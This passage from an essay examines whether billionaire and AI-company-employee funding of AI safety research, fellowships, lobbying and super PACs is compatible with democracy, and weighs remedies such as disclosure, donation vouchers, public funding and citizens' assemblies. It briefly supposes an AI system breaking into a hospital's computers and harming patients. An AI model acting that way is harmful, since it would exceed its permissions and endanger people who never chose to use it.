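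No AI safety donor is known to have made the American government an offer like that. The Horizon fellowships gave offices free experts and did not require a particular vote in return, though the donor chose to fund help on AI and biosecurity rather than, say, housing. The anti-smoking grant to the Philippine regulator is much closer to such an offer.

Her other concern is paternalism, which she defines as trying to influence people for their own good in a way that treats their judgement as inferior. It doesn't require force. A charity is being paternalistic if it hands out soap because it thinks poor people would waste cash. A donor would be too if he tried to keep AI policy out of public debate because he thought voters were too short-sighted. Paying for a campaign to persuade voters that AI is dangerous isn't paternalistic, since it leaves the judgement to them.

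The New Republic makes a related complaint about effective altruists, arguing that any calculation of how to do the most good depends on how much weight it gives each person. If cancer funders value every life equally, more money goes to the cancers of older adults. If they count the years each patient could gain, more goes to childhood cancer. Evidence can't settle which approach is right. A donor who compares a small chance of human extinction with certain harm to people alive now makes the same kind of choice, and the policies he pays for would apply to everyone.

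Lechterman (2022) argues in *The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it*, a summary of his own book, that a democracy must decide public matters collectively and on equal terms. He concludes that the public has to control the services that equal citizenship depends on, such as basic education and police protection. He accepts private help where the state fails, as long as it is temporary. He also thinks wealth shouldn't buy a larger share of public debate. A critic in Law & Liberty replies that a tyrant serves himself and so cannot be generous, but that is mainly a complaint about the book's title.

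Protection from dangerous AI is more like police protection than like an art museum. On Lechterman's view, METR would therefore be harder to justify than a think tank if it remained one of the main checks on AI companies, because donors and companies would be deciding who inspects the most powerful models. It's easier to defend as a stopgap until governments have their own inspectors. In an exchange of reviews with Saunders-Hastings in *Critical Dialogue*, Lechterman added that private bodies doing a government's job take on some of its democratic duties, such as giving the people affected a say.

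He also asked her who decides what counts as a matter of common concern. He suggested that American voters may accept donors' role in schools and hospitals, since they have never demanded that the state replace philanthropy there. She answered that the affected communities often do object, even if national elections don't show it, and that conditional gifts can rule out options before the public has discussed them. Whether something is a common concern is easier to settle for AI than for museums, because an AI system that broke into a hospital's computers would harm patients who had never chosen to use it.

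### The case for the donors

Reich himself offers one of the best defences. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013), he describes two ways foundations can help democracy. They can support public goods that the government wouldn't choose, which he calls the pluralism argument. They can also take risks on ideas that may need decades to work, which he calls the discovery argument. Politicians face elections and companies face shareholders, so neither can easily wait that long.

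The early funding of AI safety fits the discovery argument well. Musk paid for research through FLI in 2015, and in 2023 Britain set up a public institute to test advanced models. Reich says in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy* that foundations do what they should when citizens and officials approve their ideas. The British licensing paper also did little harm to democracy by that standard, since ministers heard the idea and didn't adopt it.

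But the defence gets weaker as a field matures, because paying for a twentieth report supporting a familiar conclusion isn't much of an experiment. Reich wrote "I don't know" when asked whether foundations do enough of this work to justify their subsidies.

Defenders can also extend Olson's point about shared benefits to future people, who can't vote, donate or hire a lobbyist, so a patron may have to pay for their representation. But future people can't dismiss a representative who gets their interests wrong. Andreessen says we have an obligation to our children to develop AI, while Tallinn wants to slow it down partly for their sake. Future people's need for representation is a good reason to let people fund advocates for them, but it doesn't show that a few donors should choose which advocates get heard.

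Anthropic made a different case when it announced its first gift to Public First Action. According to Birnbaum, the company wrote that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing efforts to mobilise people over AI's dangers, and that there were few organised efforts on the other side. This argument was reasonable in February 2026. Gold (2026) reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* that Brockman and several top OpenAI investors had together given Leading the Future more than $100 million, though that figure may include pledges.

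The argument that this funding balances the industry's money depends on how much each side spends. Public First spent more than Leading the Future on the midterms, but the industry still spends far more on lobbying. The argument is therefore stronger now for funding lobbyists than for funding more election advertisements.

Setting one group of billionaires against another also leaves everyone else with very little influence. Shultz (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* that Musk gave at least $276 million to help Republicans between July and mid-October. That is more than twice what both AI networks together spent on the midterms. Musk owns an AI company but has endorsed calls to slow AI down, so it isn't clear which side his money should count toward.

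### Does it matter how the money is spent?

Donors can pay for influence in several ways, and some are much easier for opponents to answer than others.

| Spending | Tax-deductible gift? | How opponents can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Yes | Check the evidence and publish a rebuttal |
| Policy fellowships | Yes | Only if they learn what the fellow advised |
| Lobbying | Through a charity, within limits | Lobby the same officials |
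| Super PAC advertisements | No | Buy advertisements of their own |

Research is the easiest kind of political spending to defend because a critic with little money can expose a bad argument. The donor still decides which questions get studied, though, and repeating an expensive experiment takes another rich donor or a government. Fellows and lobbyists give much of their advice in private, so opponents may never hear the claims they need to answer. Super PAC advertisements are public and voters make the final decision, but legislators' fear of the advertisements can also stop a bill that voters never hear about.

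Federal law already limits what a person can give directly to a candidate, to $3,500 per election in 2026. Campaigns value this "hard money" more than help from a super PAC because they control how it is spent. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* argues that employees of leading AI companies were giving enough of it to help decide congressional races. The limit restrains a lone billionaire much more than a rich workforce. If 500 employees each gave a candidate the maximum for one election, she would receive $1.75 million, while Moskovitz could give her only $3,500.

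Saunders-Hastings's objection concerns a billionaire's power, not his motives, so it would apply even if he had no investments. A financial stake gives people an additional reason to doubt his judgement, which matters most when a mistake is hard to correct. Other researchers can recheck a study that an interested donor paid for, but voters can't undo an election when they learn who paid for the advertisements. Amodei's $1 million gift to a super PAC, which Baeza Garcia reported, therefore deserves more scrutiny than a grant of the same size for published research would, although he gave it under his own name.

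A stake can also affect a whole field without anyone giving an order. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the effective altruism forum, predicts that donors with ties to Anthropic will favour evaluations and research compatible with the company's continued operation, and give little to groups that want it to slow down or stop, such as PauseAI. The prediction became harder to test when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. A better test now would be whether Anthropic's employees fund groups that want to stop the company from training any new models.

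### Can a field with one main funder be plural?

Coefficient supplied about 70% of the AI safety philanthropy counted for 2025. If it had withdrawn, the other funders would have had to more than triple their giving to make up the difference. A group that disagrees with Coefficient can still find money elsewhere, but it has fewer funders to ask and more to lose by offending Coefficient.

Reich's pluralism argument assumes that different donors will back different ideas. Education philanthropy may once have worked that way. Ravitch (2013) wrote in *Funding Conventional Wisdom* that foundations had tried diverse ways to improve schools until traditional funders such as Ford and Carnegie receded. She objected to the coordinated reforms that a few large foundations then promoted. Reich wondered whether she would have complained if the foundations had promoted her ideas. His question is a good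 one for AI safety's critics too, but a person can like a policy and still worry that everyone working on it depends on the same donor.

Reich also played down the Gates Foundation's influence by comparing its grants of $3 billion a year with the more than $600 billion that the public spent on schools. The comparison doesn't carry over to AI safety, where public funding is much less established. Coefficient can partly make up for this by funding groups that contradict one another, but those groups would still know that one organisation could end all their grants.

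More donors won't necessarily solve the problem. Saunders-Hastings calls "giving circles", whose members pool their money and choose causes together, "highly deliberative aristocratic" bodies rather than democratic ones. Several thousand newly rich employees of AI companies could be generous and thoughtful but still resemble one another far more than they resemble the public.

### Anton Leicht's warning

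In July 2026 Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, warned in *The Flood* that this new money could damage the cause it is meant to help. He expects many employees to look for ways to influence AI policy once their companies go public, but to find only a few advocacy groups in Washington, most of them committed to similar tactics. If the money flows "too narrowly and visibly", he writes, it will provoke opponents and raise suspicion.

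Leicht's main example is a draft bill that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte presented in June. It would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state AI safety laws and strengthened the federal centre that evaluates AI models. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan, including one that showed a vigil for dead children. The advertisements focused on the loss of state laws and, Leicht says, ignored the bill's safety benefits.

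Leicht thinks these groups bet that waiting would bring a better deal and that they needed a broad alliance against the industry. The alliance includes labour unions and child safety groups, most of which would never trade state laws for rules about catastrophic risk. He accepts that both bets were reasonable, but worries that politicians who care about safety and disagree with the alliance on other issues will now stay quiet. He would like new groups that appeal to different donors and to both parties.

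He admits that he liked the bill and that it probably wouldn't have passed anyway. It's also unclear whether the narrow funding caused the groups' decision, since an organisation with fifty donors might have wanted to protect state laws just as much. His prediction of a backlash seems better supported, since the White House attacked the effective altruist network in its memo two months later, although the administration had other reasons to dislike Anthropic.

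Some of the new money is already going to both parties. Shultz reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, has begun giving to Republican causes. Giving to both parties could make AI safety less partisan, but companies have long done it to gain access, and it wouldn't add the range of views that Leicht wants.

### Remedies and what they would cost

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but it wouldn't reduce anyone's power, because billionaires who disclose their grants can still make them. It could also make donors more cautious. Reich thinks a foundation worried about its reputation will avoid projects that might fail, which are the ones he wants to protect with his discovery argument.

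Spending limits would reduce donors' power directly, but they face legal obstacles in the United States. The Supreme Court has held since 1976 that limits on independent election spending violate free speech. Some of Reich's critics proposed capping a foundation's assets at $5 billion or $15 billion. Good Ventures, which reported $10.1 billion, would exceed the first cap, and might exceed the second if it holds all of Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. Moskovitz and Tuna could respond by splitting Good Ventures into several foundations or by giving as individuals. Another of Reich's ideas, according to Giving Compass, is a time limit on foundations. This would make them spend faster, which could worsen the flood that Leicht fears.

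Lechterman proposes giving every citizen a voucher to donate to an organisation. Nonprofits could pay for advocacy only with vouchers, and anyone who wanted to give more would have to buy extra ones at a rising price. If each voucher were worth $100 and the extra ones cost $100, then $200, and so on, giving an additional $1,000 would cost $5,500, and an additional $1 million would cost about $5 billion. Moskovitz could spend his entire $11 billion fortune and deliver only about $1.5 million. Prices that steep would nearly end large private gifts for advocacy, which would probably conflict with free speech in America. Officials would also have to decide which AI safety work counts as advocacy and which as research, a question critics and defenders already dispute.

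Saunders-Hastings suggests a milder change: allowing tax deductions only for gifts without restrictions. Grantees would have more freedom, although those hoping for another grant would still try to please the donor. Some restrictions are also useful. Anthropic, for example, at least tried to keep company money away from candidates by banning the use of its gift for elections.

Recruiting more donors is easier than changing the law, and it would protect groups from losing all their money at once. The groups would spend more time raising funds, though, and rival groups might support incompatible bills. Legislators would then find it harder to choose, but they would see more accurately what safety advocates disagree about.

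Public funding makes the most sense for research and for testing AI models. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Philanthropy in Democratic Societies* points out that governments have long provided most of the early money for basic science and used expert review to choose projects. The main drawback, apart from the expense, is political interference. Reich cites a Senate vote to stop the National Science Foundation from funding nearly all political science research. An administration that mocks effective altruism on social media might likewise cut off funding for AI safety research. Public money suits advocacy less well, because groups that criticise the government would depend on it for income.

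Ordinary citizens could make some of these decisions. In Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, Saunders-Hastings proposes cutting the tax breaks for foundations and using the money for a public contest. Anyone could propose a project, and a jury or lottery would award sums of $10 million or $50 million. A lottery would keep billionaires from choosing the winners, but it would fund some bad projects.

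A citizens' assembly would let randomly chosen people advise on AI policy. Ireland used one for abortion law, and in 2017 its 99 members recommended reforms that voters supported in a referendum the next year. Assemblies take months, and legislators can ignore their advice. An assembly on AI would also need experts to brief it, and many of those available have worked for AI companies or received grants from safety donors. The organisers would have to tell members who had paid each expert, and include some experts whom neither side had funded.
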